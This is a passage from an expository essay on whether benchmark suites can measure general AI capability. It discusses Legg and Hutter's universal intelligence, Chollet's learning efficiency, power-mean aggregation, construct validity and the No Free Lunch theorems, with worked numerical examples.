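Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, tried to avoid that decision by including every task a computer could simulate. They define the universal intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = sum over all environments μ of 2^(−*K*(μ)) × *V*(π, μ)

An environment is anything that receives the agent's actions and sends back observations and rewards, such as a game. *V* is the total reward the agent can expect there, which never exceeds 1. *K* is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight, so one that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much.

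Some such weighting is unavoidable, because infinitely many environments cannot all have the same positive weight. Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because they consider preferring simple explanations part of intelligence. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next.

Specialized systems score low under the definition. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at the highest level, would earn little reward in any environment other than chess. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards, because that program can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment.

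However, the result depends on an arbitrary choice of programming language, or more exactly of the "reference machine" that runs the programs, because this choice affects program length. Suppose the four tasks in the example were the only environments and the first three were equally complex. If task 4 were one bit simpler than the others, it would have 40% of the weight, and Y would lead by 69 to 58. If it were one bit more complex, it would have about 14%, and X would lead by 79 to 69. Changing the reference machine can easily shift complexities by more than that. For this reason, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), co-written by one of the definition's inventors, concludes that this kind of intelligence is "entirely subjective". *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less determine almost the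 whole score, although nearly all environments are more complex than that.

No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so nobody can compute Υ exactly. A practical test would run each agent in a large sample of simulated environments and combine the results, as *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) describes. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) takes a similar approach and notes that the original definition is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. Suites of exam questions and software repair tasks do not resemble such a sample, so a high win rate on them is weak evidence about Υ.

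Legg and Hutter accept that their definition is impractical and defend it with a comparison to randomness. If mathematicians defined a random sequence as one that passes a particular list of tests, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passes them all. They argue that it is better to define the concept independently and then look for better tests of it. By the same reasoning, general capability should not be defined as a high score on a particular suite. Under that definition, no one could say that a developer had gamed the suite.

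### Efficiency in learning new skills

According to Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, skill is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can "buy" as much of it as they like with built-in knowledge and training data. Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Each task contributes, roughly,

value of the task × skill reached × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

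The result is an average over a stated range of tasks. Priors are the relevant information a system has before training, and experience is the relevant new information it receives during training. Generalisation difficulty runs from 0, when the simplest solution to the training examples also works in the test, up to 1, and is higher the more that solution has to change.

For example, suppose two systems, both with priors of 0.2, reach the same skill on a task with a difficulty of 0.6. The first needs experience of 0.3 and the second 0.6. Leaving out value and skill, which are the same for both, the first scores 0.6/(0.2 + 0.3) = 1.2 and the second 0.6/(0.2 + 0.6) = 0.75.

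Final scores alone therefore cannot rank X and Y. Even if both had the same priors and experience, their ranking would depend on the skill threshold for success, because the main version of the formula gives no credit below it. With a threshold of 60, Y succeeds on four tasks and X on three, but with a threshold of 80, X still succeeds on three and Y on none.

A suite that measured how efficiently systems learn new tasks would need tasks that developers could not prepare for, a list of the knowledge it assumes, and a record of how much practice each system needed to reach a set level. Chollet adds that a comparison is fair only if the systems can all learn the same tasks to that level and start with similar knowledge. Ordinary suites record none of this. Chollet's exact formula also uses the lengths of shortest programs, so testers could only approximate it.

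The definition is less broadly useful than its name suggests. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a discussion of Chollet's paper, treats efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but questions whether intelligence reduces to it. A company choosing a system for work that will not change also has little reason to care how efficiently the system learned that work. Efficiency matters more when the work keeps changing, and a fixed suite is least informative in that case.

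Chollet rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to measure all intelligence on one absolute scale. People navigate well in two dimensions but can barely do so in four. They are good at finding a short route through a small set of points but very bad at finding the longest one. If human intelligence is specialised, "general" only has meaning relative to a range of tasks. Chollet recommends using the range that people can handle.

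### Breadth without weak areas

*AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* (Hernández-Orallo, 2019) offers another definition, in which a general agent is one that has similar success across a wide range of tasks. A system that does equally badly on every task would meet this definition, so general capability also has to include a measure of ability.

The geometric mean, which the earlier comparison of aggregation methods introduced, does this. For X it is the fourth root of 90 × 90 × 90 × 10, or about 52. For Y it is 69, so Y now leads by 17 points. All the power means, including this one, come from one formula with an exponent *p*:

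power mean = ((*s*₁^*p* + *s*₂^*p* + … + *s*ₙ^*p*) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

This is the ordinary mean when *p* = 1, and it approaches the geometric mean as *p* approaches 0. When *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which penalises low scores still more, and as *p* falls further it approaches the system's lowest score. The lower the exponent, the less a system's strengths can make up for its weaknesses. X leads Y only if *p* is above about 0.92, so even a slight penalty for unevenness puts Y first.

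*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) averages the power mean over all exponents from −1 to 1 rather than choosing one. Fourati applied this method to ratings of GPT-4 and GPT-5 published by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues in 2025. The ratings cover ten areas of ability taken from research on human intelligence, including mathematics, working memory and visual processing. A rating of 100% in an area represents the level of a well-educated adult. The table adds X and Y for comparison.

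| System | *p* = 1 (mean) | *p* = 0.5 | *p* = 0 (geometric) | *p* = −0.5 | *p* = −1 (harmonic) | Average over *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 70 | 62.5 | 52 | 40 | 30 | 51 |
| Y | 69 | 69 | 69 | 69 | 69 | 69 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

GPT-5's figure falls from 58% to 24% mainly because it scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Raising that score to 30 would increase the ordinary mean by three points, to 61, and the geometric mean from 16 to about 55. This sensitivity helps a developer decide what to fix, but it also makes the result depend heavily on a single score. A true zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaced zeros with one millionth of full marks. Using 1% of full marks instead would raise GPT-5's geometric mean to about 40. Combining memory storage and retrieval into one area would also have removed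 the zero.

Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. Fourati points out that these scores are closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support for the 24% figure, since easier or harder puzzles would have given different percentages. GPT-5 also dates from 2025, so its scores are little evidence about the best models of late 2026.

The method can reverse the order of real systems. Fourati lists developers' scores for four models on 17 benchmarks, with Gemini 3 Pro well ahead at 67% on the combined measure. GPT-5.1 beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 13 of the 17 benchmarks and had the higher mean, 58.2 against 56.5, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the higher geometric mean, 42.3 against 39.7. The main reason is one test of locating items on a computer screen, on which GPT-5.1 scored 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36.2. Without that test, GPT-5.1 leads on the geometric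 mean too. The geometric mean can also exaggerate noise in very low scores. On a set of difficult contest problems, the two models scored 1.0 and 1.6, and that gap affects the geometric mean as much as a gap between 50 and 80.

A suite can justify a claim of breadth only if it tests every area that matters, because a power mean cannot penalise a gap that nobody measured. What each test gives credit for also matters. In *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second on its headline index. Yet at maximum effort, the model guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly in the firm's test of factual knowledge. The firm calls this share the "hallucination rate". In late October, it measured a rate of 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort.

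The rate is easy to misread because it is the share of wrong answers among only the questions a model fails to answer correctly. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, a rate of 59% means about 24 wrong answers and 16 admissions that it does not know. A rate of 11% means about 4 wrong answers and 36 admissions. Both models would score 60% for accuracy, and either could rank second on the index, but someone who relies on the answers without checking them would be much safer with the model that has the 11% rate.

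### A common factor

A common factor is a single estimated quantity that accounts for much of the variation in scores across benchmarks. In the simplest model,

score = benchmark's average + (benchmark's loading × system's factor value) + remainder

The loading measures how strongly results on that benchmark rise and fall with the factor. By this definition, the most capable system has the highest factor value, and a benchmark unrelated to the others has little influence. If task 4 had a low loading, failing it would barely lower X's factor value.

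The four scores of X and Y aren't enough to determine this, because loadings are estimated from how scores vary across many systems. A suite would need varied benchmarks and a large, varied group of systems, and a different group could give different loadings. Hernández-Orallo notes that correlations between tests depend on both the tests and the population. They therefore don't show whether one system performs evenly across tests.

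Even a strong common factor only summarises performance on the kinds of task tested. Chollet compares it to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and jump well, so a set of athletic tests would produce a common factor. But those tests would all involve activities humans can do, and a very fit person still could not survive on the surface of Venus.

The factor may also measure something other than ability. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the dominant factor in a large set of language-model results appeared to stand in for model size. Larger models tend to do better on nearly everything, so scores on different benchmarks rise together. Kearns proposes a statistical model in which size influences several separate abilities, and those abilities, plus measurement error, produce the scores. It predicted results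 on benchmarks left out of the fitting more accurately than an approach based on size and performance trends. A stand-in for size can still predict scores well, but that doesn't make it a general ability, however much of the variation it explains.

### Whether any finite suite can be general

All these definitions refer to more tasks than anyone can test. Raji, Bender and colleagues, in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argue that no dataset can bridge the gap. The title alludes to a children's book in which a character visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world, then opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outside. Their argument has four main premises:

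1. The designers of supposedly general benchmarks choose tasks for convenience. GLUE's tasks, for example, came from an informal survey of colleagues, without a theory of what language understanding involves.
2. Every dataset is finite and closed, whereas general ability concerns an open-ended range of situations. ImageNet has over 14 million images, but they tend to show objects in the centre, and none can show things that do not exist yet.
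3. Every dataset reflects a point of view. ImageNet would look very different if its makers had searched for images in Hindi, and GLUE tests English, not language as such.
4. Size does not make a dataset representative, because a large closed collection is still closed.

Raji and colleagues conclude that better design cannot rescue general benchmarks, and that benchmarks should measure specific things.

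The premises are largely correct, but they don't establish that conclusion. Convenience is an avoidable fault of particular benchmarks, and finiteness is not an obstacle by itself. A poll of a thousand voters can represent millions because the pollster knows who counts as a voter and gives each of them a known chance of being selected. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) sets out the corresponding conditions for a benchmark. The items must be independent draws from one fixed distribution, there must be enough of them, and the systems must not have been built using them. If these conditions hold, the score is a good estimate of performance on the whole population of items.

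The reply works only if someone has specified the population. A tester cannot sample "tasks in general", just as a pollster could not sample "people in general, including those not yet born". The premise about viewpoint is still partly right, because the choice of population reflects someone's priorities. But a tester who states that choice, for example "office tasks that British accountants did in 2026", lets readers judge whether it suits them. The argument does refute claims of generality that don't state a range of tasks, and many people read a headline index as such a claim.

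*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only 17.1% drew any of their items at random from a defined range of tasks. Another 12.3% relied entirely on data that happened to be available. Using whatever data is available can distort results in ways that are easy to miss. For example, the AIME mathematics exam does not allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, and a high score would not show that a model can handle large numbers.

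*OmniaBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents from Huawei Cloud and Peking University researchers, comes closer to defining the range of tasks it covers before creating them. Its designers used app stores, product documents and industry classifications to list 90 broad areas of use, divided these into 354 narrower ones, and created 1,431 tasks from the list. Readers can check the list for missing areas, which is impossible when a benchmark only claims to be general. But the leaderboard uses a harder subset of 644 tasks, so the top scores of 58.54 and 57.14 do not measure the share of ordinary work the models would complete.

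### Construct validity

Psychologists faced a similar problem with tests of intelligence and personality, which no one can observe directly. They use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat construct validity as a matter of argument, because a score supports a conclusion only together with further assumptions. A researcher should state the intended conclusion, list the assumptions it needs, gather evidence for and against each, and narrow the conclusion if the evidence is weak.

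For X and Y, one might conclude that X will do better for a firm whose work divides equally among the four tasks. This holds only if the tests resemble the firm's versions of those tasks and a point on one task is worth as much to the firm as a point on another. The firm can check both assumptions. If failure on task 4 would lose it a client, the second is false, and X's one-point lead is no reason to choose X. If the conclusion is instead that X is "more capable in general", the firm has nothing so definite to check until someone defines that phrase.

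Many benchmark designers leave out parts of this argument. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts examine the 445 benchmarks and found that 78.2% of the papers defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% presented evidence of construct validity, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Two reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately, so these percentages are approximate. The percentages also describe what the papers reported, and a benchmark can measure the right thing even if its designers never showed that it does.

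A suite can measure ability better than a single test if the errors in its benchmarks are unrelated. Kearns argues that even if every mathematics benchmark has problems, combining many of them should give a better estimate of mathematical ability, because separate errors tend to cancel out. Shared errors do not cancel. Skill at multiple-choice questions, for example, raises scores on every benchmark in that format, so adding more of them would make the estimate look more certain without correcting it.

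## What the No Free Lunch theorems do and do not rule out

The remaining premise is that ability carries over to tasks outside the suite. Some people reject this premise, citing the No Free Lunch theorems. Roughly, all methods perform equally well on average over all possible problems, so a method that beats its rivals on some problems must do worse than them on others. If that held for the tasks people care about, a high win rate on one suite would be no reason to expect success elsewhere. The theorems are correct, but their average includes a vast number of problems on which nobody could learn anything.

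### The theorem for learning

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved the version for learning from examples. A learner here is any rule that takes some inputs with their correct labels and predicts the labels of other inputs. The theorem has three conditions:

1. Only predictions about inputs outside the training examples count.
2. The measure of error is the share of those predictions that are wrong.
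3. The average covers every possible way of labelling the inputs, with equal weight for each.

Under these conditions, every learner has the same expected error. With two possible labels it is 50%, the same as guessing. With ten it is 90%, by the general formula in Lattimore and Hutter (2011), *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*.

With three inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, there are 2³ = 8 possible labellings, few enough to check by hand. A learner sees the label of input 1 and predicts the other two. One learner, Copy, predicts that both match the first label, and another, Reverse, predicts that both differ from it.

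| Labels of inputs 1, 2 and 3 | Copy: correct predictions | Reverse: correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 8 of 16 | 8 of 16 |

Any other learner gets the same total. If the first label is 0, four labellings are still possible, and the learner makes the same two predictions for all four. Both predictions are right in one labelling, exactly one is right in two, and neither is right in the last, so four of the eight predictions are correct. The count is the same if the first label is 1.

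The same argument holds with more inputs. Of all the labellings that agree with the examples, half give a particular unseen input the label 0 and half give it the label 1, so the examples contain no information about that input's label. For an AI system, the examples are its training data and the unseen inputs are tasks not in that data.

However, it matters how error is measured. Suppose a learner could answer with any number from 0 to 1, and the error was the squared distance from the true label, which is either 0 or 1. Averaged over all possible labellings, a learner that always answered 0.5 would have an error of 0.25, while one that only answered 0 or 1 would have an error of 0.5. In a companion paper, *The Existence of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996), Wolpert examined differences that do exist between learners.

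### The theorem for search

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a similar result for search. A search algorithm looks for a high or low value of some function by trying one point after another, as a delivery company might try different routes and record the length of each. The number of points and the number of possible values are both finite. The algorithm chooses each new point using the values it has found so far, and never tries the same point twice. For any two algorithms A and B and any number of trials *m*,

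sum over all functions *f* of P(values found | *f*, *m*, A) = sum over all functions *f* of P(values found | *f*, *m*, B)

Here P is the probability that the algorithm finds a particular sequence of values when it searches *f*. Any performance measure that depends only on the values found therefore has the same average over all functions for A and B.

The proof goes one trial at a time. Whichever point an algorithm tries first, each possible value occurs there in the same number of functions. Among the functions that agree with that first result, each untried point takes every value equally often, so the choice of the second point makes no difference, and the same holds for every later trial. An algorithm that moves towards higher values is therefore no better at finding a high value, on average, than one that moves towards lower ones. According to a formula in Igel and Toussaint, *Recent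 Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, if exactly one of 99 points is best, every algorithm needs 50 trials on average to find it.

Wolpert and Macready called comparisons on a few sample problems "of limited utility" and warned readers to be very wary of generalising from them to other problems.

### Performance as a match between system and tasks

If general capability is defined as average performance over stated tasks, computed as a weighted sum, then the average over all problems is a special case in which each problem's weight is its probability.

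This sum is an inner product of two lists of numbers, one describing the world and the other describing the algorithm. An algorithm does well if it performs best on the most probable problems. Wolpert and Macready give the example of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. Years of research have produced algorithms that suit the kinds of map researchers care about, but those algorithms may not suit an arbitrary function.

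The accuracy of Copy and Reverse depends heavily on the probabilities of the eight labellings. Suppose that 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 1 each have a probability of 40%, and that the other six share the remaining 20% equally. Copy's predictions are then right 87% of the time and Reverse's 13%. If 0, 1, 1 and 1, 0, 0 each have a probability of 40% instead, the two figures swap.

The No Free Lunch theorems describe average performance when every conceivable task has equal weight. A benchmark suite gives weight only to the tasks it contains, so whether the top system on a suite also leads on other tasks depends on how similar those tasks are to the ones in the suite.

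### Two professors and eight wins in ten

In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), Wolpert applies the learning theorem to win rates, using an example of contests between two professors, Smith and Jones. Each professor proposes a search algorithm for every problem they receive, and someone records whose algorithm did better. One observer predicts that whoever won most of the past contests will keep winning, while another predicts that the past loser will start to win.

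Each observer is a learner whose inputs are search problems, each labeled with the name of its winner. By the theorem, the two observers are right equally often over all possible ways of assigning winners to problems, even if Jones always proposes to search at random.

The same applies if we replace the professors with AI systems and the search problems with benchmarks. Copy and Reverse are then the two observers, with one past contest and two still to come. Under Wolpert's argument, past wins can still be evidence, but only in combination with an assumption about how the untried problems relate to the tried ones.

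Suppose system A has beaten system B on 8 of 10 benchmarks, with no ties. The chance that A wins the next one depends on what we assume.

| Assumption before any results | Probability of the observed ten results, then a win | Probability of the observed ten results, then a loss | Chance that A wins next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every sequence of 11 results is equally likely | 1/2,048 | 1/2,048 | 1/2 |
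| A has the same unknown chance of winning each benchmark, and all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely | 1/660 | 1/1,980 | 9/12 |

The first row shows the theorem's assumption. Of the 2¹¹ = 2,048 possible sequences of 11 results, two begin with the ten results we have seen, and A wins the last benchmark in one of those two.

In the second row, every total from 0 to 11 wins has a probability of 1/12. There are 55 sequences with nine wins, so each has a probability of 1/(12 × 55) = 1/660. There are 165 sequences with eight wins, so each has a probability of 1/(12 × 165) = 1/1,980. A ninth win is therefore three times as likely as a third loss. After *k* wins in *n* contests, the chance of another win is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). This rule goes back to Laplace. Schurz (2020), in *Meta-Induction*, contrasts it with the first assumption, under which that chance is always 1/2.

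Both rows treat the benchmarks as exchangeable, meaning that the order of the results doesn't affect their probability. They differ in whether we can learn A's chance of winning from the results. Treating every sequence as equally likely means being certain in advance that each result is a fair coin toss, so it is not a neutral assumption. Over 1,000 benchmarks, it implies a probability of about 99.9% that A wins between 45% and 55% of them. The second assumption allows that A may be better than B, so A's wins count as evidence that it is better.

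The decisive assumption is that A has the same unknown chance of winning the next benchmark as it had on the previous ones. This is reasonable if all the benchmarks come from one pool of similar tests, but doubtful if the first ten test mathematics and the next task is to negotiate a contract.

Even then, other answers besides 9/12 are reasonable. Someone who already knows that A and B are closely matched might start as if they had seen 20 wins and 20 losses. After 8 wins in 10, they would estimate 28/50, or 56%.

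### Equal averages and unequal wins

Under the theorems, all methods have the same distribution of scores, but not necessarily the same number of wins. Suppose two systems have these scores on three equally likely problems.

| System | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Mean | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| Second | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 33% |

Each system scores 1, 2 and 3 once, so no measure computed from one system's scores alone can distinguish them. But the first system wins two of the three problems by one point each and loses the third by two. When Wolpert writes that an algorithm loses on as many problems as it wins, he weights each win and loss by its margin.

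This can also happen when the average covers all possible search problems. For example, if three points, *a*, *b* and *c*, can each have a value of 1, 2 or 3, there are 27 possible functions. Two algorithms each try two points, and each algorithm's score is the sum of the values it finds.

- The first algorithm tries *a*. If the value is 3 it tries *b* next, and otherwise *c*.
- The second algorithm tries *b*. If the value is 1 it tries *a* next, and otherwise *c*.

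The two algorithms have the same distribution of scores over the 27 functions, as the theorem requires. But the second wins on nine functions, the first wins on eight, and they tie on ten, so the search theorem does not force win rates to 50%. The theorem for learning with two labels does force them to 50% if both learners see the same examples, because exactly one learner is right wherever they disagree.

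Wolpert and Macready studied a related difference, which they called a "head-to-head" distinction, where one algorithm sometimes beats another by a certain margin but never loses to it by that margin. In the table of three problems, the second system beats the first by two points once, and the first never beats the second by two. Wolpert and Macready proved that such pairs of search algorithms exist, but did not know how common they are.

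Because win rates ignore margins, a system could have a win rate above 50% over all possible search problems without a better average score.

### Problems that meet the theorems' condition

The most common reply to the theorems is that people don't face all possible problems equally often. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) make this criticism precise in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*. If every labelling is equally likely, the chance that a new input has a given label is still 50% after any number of examples. Weighting all labellings equally therefore assumes that learning is impossible, so it is unsurprising that all learners do equally well. Schurz (2023), replying to Wolpert in *Meta induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem*, likewise objects that the theorem rests on one particular starting assumption that works against learning from experience.

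Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend a weaker claim that needs no weights. Any rule that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another rule does well. For example, Copy fails completely on 0, 1, 1, where Reverse succeeds. Every such rule must therefore favour some kinds of problem over others.

This weaker claim does not make all rules equal. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite results by the philosopher Gordon Belot on predicting endless sequences. For every rule in those settings, another rule does well wherever the first does, and in further situations too. "More capable" can therefore have a clear meaning even if no most capable system can exist. The blog post *Don't cite the No Free Lunch Theorem* (2019) makes a similar point about common methods. Its author knows of no theoretical reason why one could not always beat another in a world where learning is possible.

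The No Free Lunch theorem for search applies only to certain sets of problems. Igel and Toussaint explain that if all the functions in a set are equally likely, all algorithms perform equally if and only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling any function's values among the points produces a function that is also in the set. With four points, the four functions that have a value of 1 at one point and 0 at the other three form such a set, because shuffling only moves the 1. Adding a single function with a value of 1 at two points and 0 at the other two makes the set no longer closed, because shuffling that function produces others that are missing.

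Few sets have this property, and the share that do falls very quickly as the number of points grows. If each point has one of two values, Igel and Toussaint's formula gives the following numbers.

| Points | Possible functions | Non-empty sets of functions | Sets closed under permutation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 255 | 15 |
| 4 | 16 | 65,535 | 31 |
| 5 | 32 | About 4.3 billion | 63 |

These figures alone prove little about real problems, because nobody picks a set of problems at random. Igel and Toussaint argue more convincingly that realistic limits on how functions behave violate the condition. For example, the noon temperature can be −5°C in January and 30°C in July, but it seldom changes by 35 degrees overnight. Shuffling the days of a year would produce many such jumps, so a set of realistic temperature records isn't closed under permutation. The same applies to any set of functions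 whose values cannot differ as much between neighbouring points as between distant ones, or that have fewer separate low points than the maximum possible.

Igel and Toussaint also extended the result to functions that are not equally likely. All algorithms perform equally if and only if any two functions that contain the same values in a different arrangement have the same probability. For example, a realistic January-to-December temperature record would have to be exactly as probable as a random shuffle of it. The theorem for search therefore almost certainly doesn't cover any realistic collection of problems. This doesn't show how much algorithms differ, so Igel and Toussaint promise only a "free appetizer", meaning a small advantage.

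### Simplicity as a shared structure

Another reply is that real problems tend to be simple, meaning that a short description captures their pattern. Simplicity is again measured by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the data. Most possible data sets have no short description. For example, at most one bit string in 512 has a program at least ten bits shorter than itself. Weighting all labellings equally therefore puts nearly all the weight on data that look like coin tosses.

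Lattimore and Hutter illustrate this with the colour of the sky. Even if people have classified it as blue for 1,000 years, giving all possible histories equal weight makes green as likely as blue tomorrow. They propose giving simple histories more weight, much as Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence gives more weight to simple environments. They then prove that some algorithm does better than chance when most of the inputs serve as training examples. They acknowledge that this result is "extremely weak", because the advantage may be tiny.

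They also describe a classifier that chooses the simplest pattern consistent with its examples. It makes few errors on problems with a simple pattern, but only if the examples are varied enough. Suppose the inputs are the 16 four-bit strings, from 0000 to 1111, and each string's label is its first bit. If the examples are the first eight strings, all their labels are 0. The simplest consistent pattern is then likely to be that every label is 0, which is wrong for the other eight strings. If the examples are chosen at random, the classifier will very likely find the right pattern.

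A benchmark suite can mislead in the same way. Even if the world is simple, results from a narrow set of tests may fit a pattern that doesn't hold elsewhere. A developer who sees one model win every test of short, well-defined questions might conclude that it is better at everything, when it is better only at questions of that kind. Varied tests make this mistake less likely.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, looked for evidence that real data are simple and that neural networks favour simple patterns. They ran several experiments:

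- They used trained networks to compress the labels of real data sets. Most labels took up far less space than random labels would, even counting the space needed for the network.
- They turned tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images, with one pixel for each column, and trained image-recognition networks on them. The networks still predicted well, although neighbouring pixels had no meaningful relationship.
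- They measured the probability that GPT-3 models gave to number sequences from simple formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15, which comes from (2 + *i*) × *i*. The probability fell exponentially as the formulas became more complex, and larger models preferred simple sequences more strongly.
- They generated sequences of ten symbols with GPT-2 models whose parameters were still random. These untrained models also favoured repetitive sequences.

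GPT-3 could have learned its preference from human writing. The untrained model in the last experiment had not been trained on any text, so its preference must come at least partly from the design of the network. Together, the experiments are good evidence that very different tasks share some structure and that one kind of system can exploit it. They help explain why transformers, the type of network behind most language models, have replaced specialised methods in so many fields. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the theorems are "not directly" relevant to building real models.

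However, the experiments don't show which of two systems will do better on a new task. The image networks did well at predicting airline delays, but that doesn't mean they beat methods made for tabular data. If two language models are both biased towards simple patterns, that is a reason to expect both to do better than chance outside the suite, but not to expect the leader to stay ahead. Goldblum and colleagues also note that transformers fail at some simple problems with a recursive structure, so the bias doesn't extend to every simple pattern.

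If someone picked the best of 100 million models by their scores on 20,000 items, the probability would be more than 99% that the winner's error on new items was within 3.4 percentage points of its measured error. Lucky selection is therefore unlikely to explain much of the winner's score. But this calculation applies only when the new items come from the same source as the old ones, which is in doubt for tasks outside the suite.

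### Wolpert's rejoinder

Wolpert weights all problems equally as a mathematical tool, not as a claim about the real world. He argues that even if problems are not equally likely, that fact alone does not favour any algorithm. For example, Copy does better than Reverse if the labellings 0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 1 are the most probable, but worse if 0, 1, 1 and 1, 0, 0 are. Knowing only that some labellings are more probable than others therefore gives no reason to prefer Copy.

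Wolpert proved a more general version of this, in which every search algorithm performs equally when we average over all possible probability distributions instead of all possible problems. In *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, Wolpert (2021) loosely summarises the equivalent result for learning as there being "as many priors" that favour one algorithm over another as the reverse. A prior is the set of probabilities we start from.

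This result is compatible with Igel and Toussaint's finding that a randomly chosen distribution has zero probability of satisfying the theorem's condition. Under nearly every distribution, some algorithms perform better than others, but which ones perform better depends on the distribution.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that to count priors for and against an algorithm, Wolpert must give all priors equal weight, which needs as much justification as giving all problems equal weight. They also doubt that it makes sense to assign objective probabilities to whole learning situations. Their reply is a strong objection to the claim that all algorithms are equal until someone proves otherwise. But it gives no reason to prefer any particular algorithm, so Wolpert's narrower point still stands. Similarly, *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) accepts that the theorems no longer apply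 under reasonable assumptions about the problems, but argues that any procedure for choosing those assumptions also needs justification.

Sala and Müller (2020), in *Benchmarking for Metaheuristic Black-Box Optimization*, apply the theorems to test suites for search algorithms. Many researchers took the exceptions to the theorems as a reason to keep looking for an all-purpose algorithm by testing candidates on popular benchmark functions. But nobody knows how those functions relate to problems in industry, such as car design. Sala and Müller recommend that researchers state which class of problems a benchmark represents. The results then support a conclusion about other problems in that class, provided that success on one problem makes success on similar ones likely. They add that it isn't yet clear what "similar" means for many real problems.

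People who compare AI systems usually know more than that real-world problems are not uniformly distributed. They can check whether systems that led on earlier suites also did better on later tasks, and whether scores on different benchmarks correlate. A strict sceptic could object that this relies on past success to predict future success, which is the practice being questioned. The philosopher David Hume raised this problem in the eighteenth century, and the No Free Lunch theorems are in part a mathematical form of it. But the objection applies equally to medicine and physics, so it gives no special reason to distrust benchmarks.

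Wolpert's own example supports this reading. In cross-validation, a researcher holds back part of the data, tests several learners on it and keeps the best, while in anti-cross-validation the researcher keeps the worst. Under the theorems, the two methods perform equally well over all possible problems, yet Wolpert finds it hard to imagine a scientist who would choose anti-cross-validation. He regards cross-validation as a formal version of the scientific method, and writes that the assumption behind it also justifies contests that judge algorithms on hidden test data. Nobody has stated that assumption mathematically. Wolpert speculates that head-to-head distinctions might eventually justify cross-validation without it.

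### Whether the theorems make general intelligence impossible

According to AISafety.info, a website that explains the risks of advanced AI, some people have argued that the theorems make fully general intelligence impossible, so worries about it are exaggerated. The argument would be sound if "fully general" meant better than every other system on average over all logically possible tasks. No system can do that, at least when the measure is the share of wrong predictions. Nor can a single rule succeed in every situation where some rule could.

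The general intelligence that people worry about or hope for is a system that is very good at a wide range of real-world tasks. AISafety.info argues that such a system needs to work in only one universe, which has a great deal of structure. This argument is convincing. The No Free Lunch theorems also apply to human learning, if we treat it as a rule for drawing conclusions from data, and people have still learned chemistry, law and carpentry. If the theorems ruled out a machine that was better than people at all three, they would also rule out people who are better than a random guesser at all three.

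A system's success on some problems can be offset by losses on others that are too small to notice. With 20 unseen inputs and two labels, there are 1,048,576 possible labellings. Suppose one learner is 40 percentage points more accurate than another on the 100 labellings that occur in practice. It then has to be less accurate on the rest by an average of only 0.004 points. A world in which it did badly at everything would have to be very strange. A contributor to *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies*, an online discussion, describes one in which seeing any pattern makes that pattern less likely to recur.

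Some real tasks have no structure to exploit, such as guessing a password that a computer generated at random. All systems without inside information do equally badly at these, so such tasks don't prevent one system from being more capable than the rest. The theorems are consistent with one system beating every rival at every task people want done, and also with the leader of a suite being mediocre at everything outside it.

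## Whether one common factor explains scores across benchmarks

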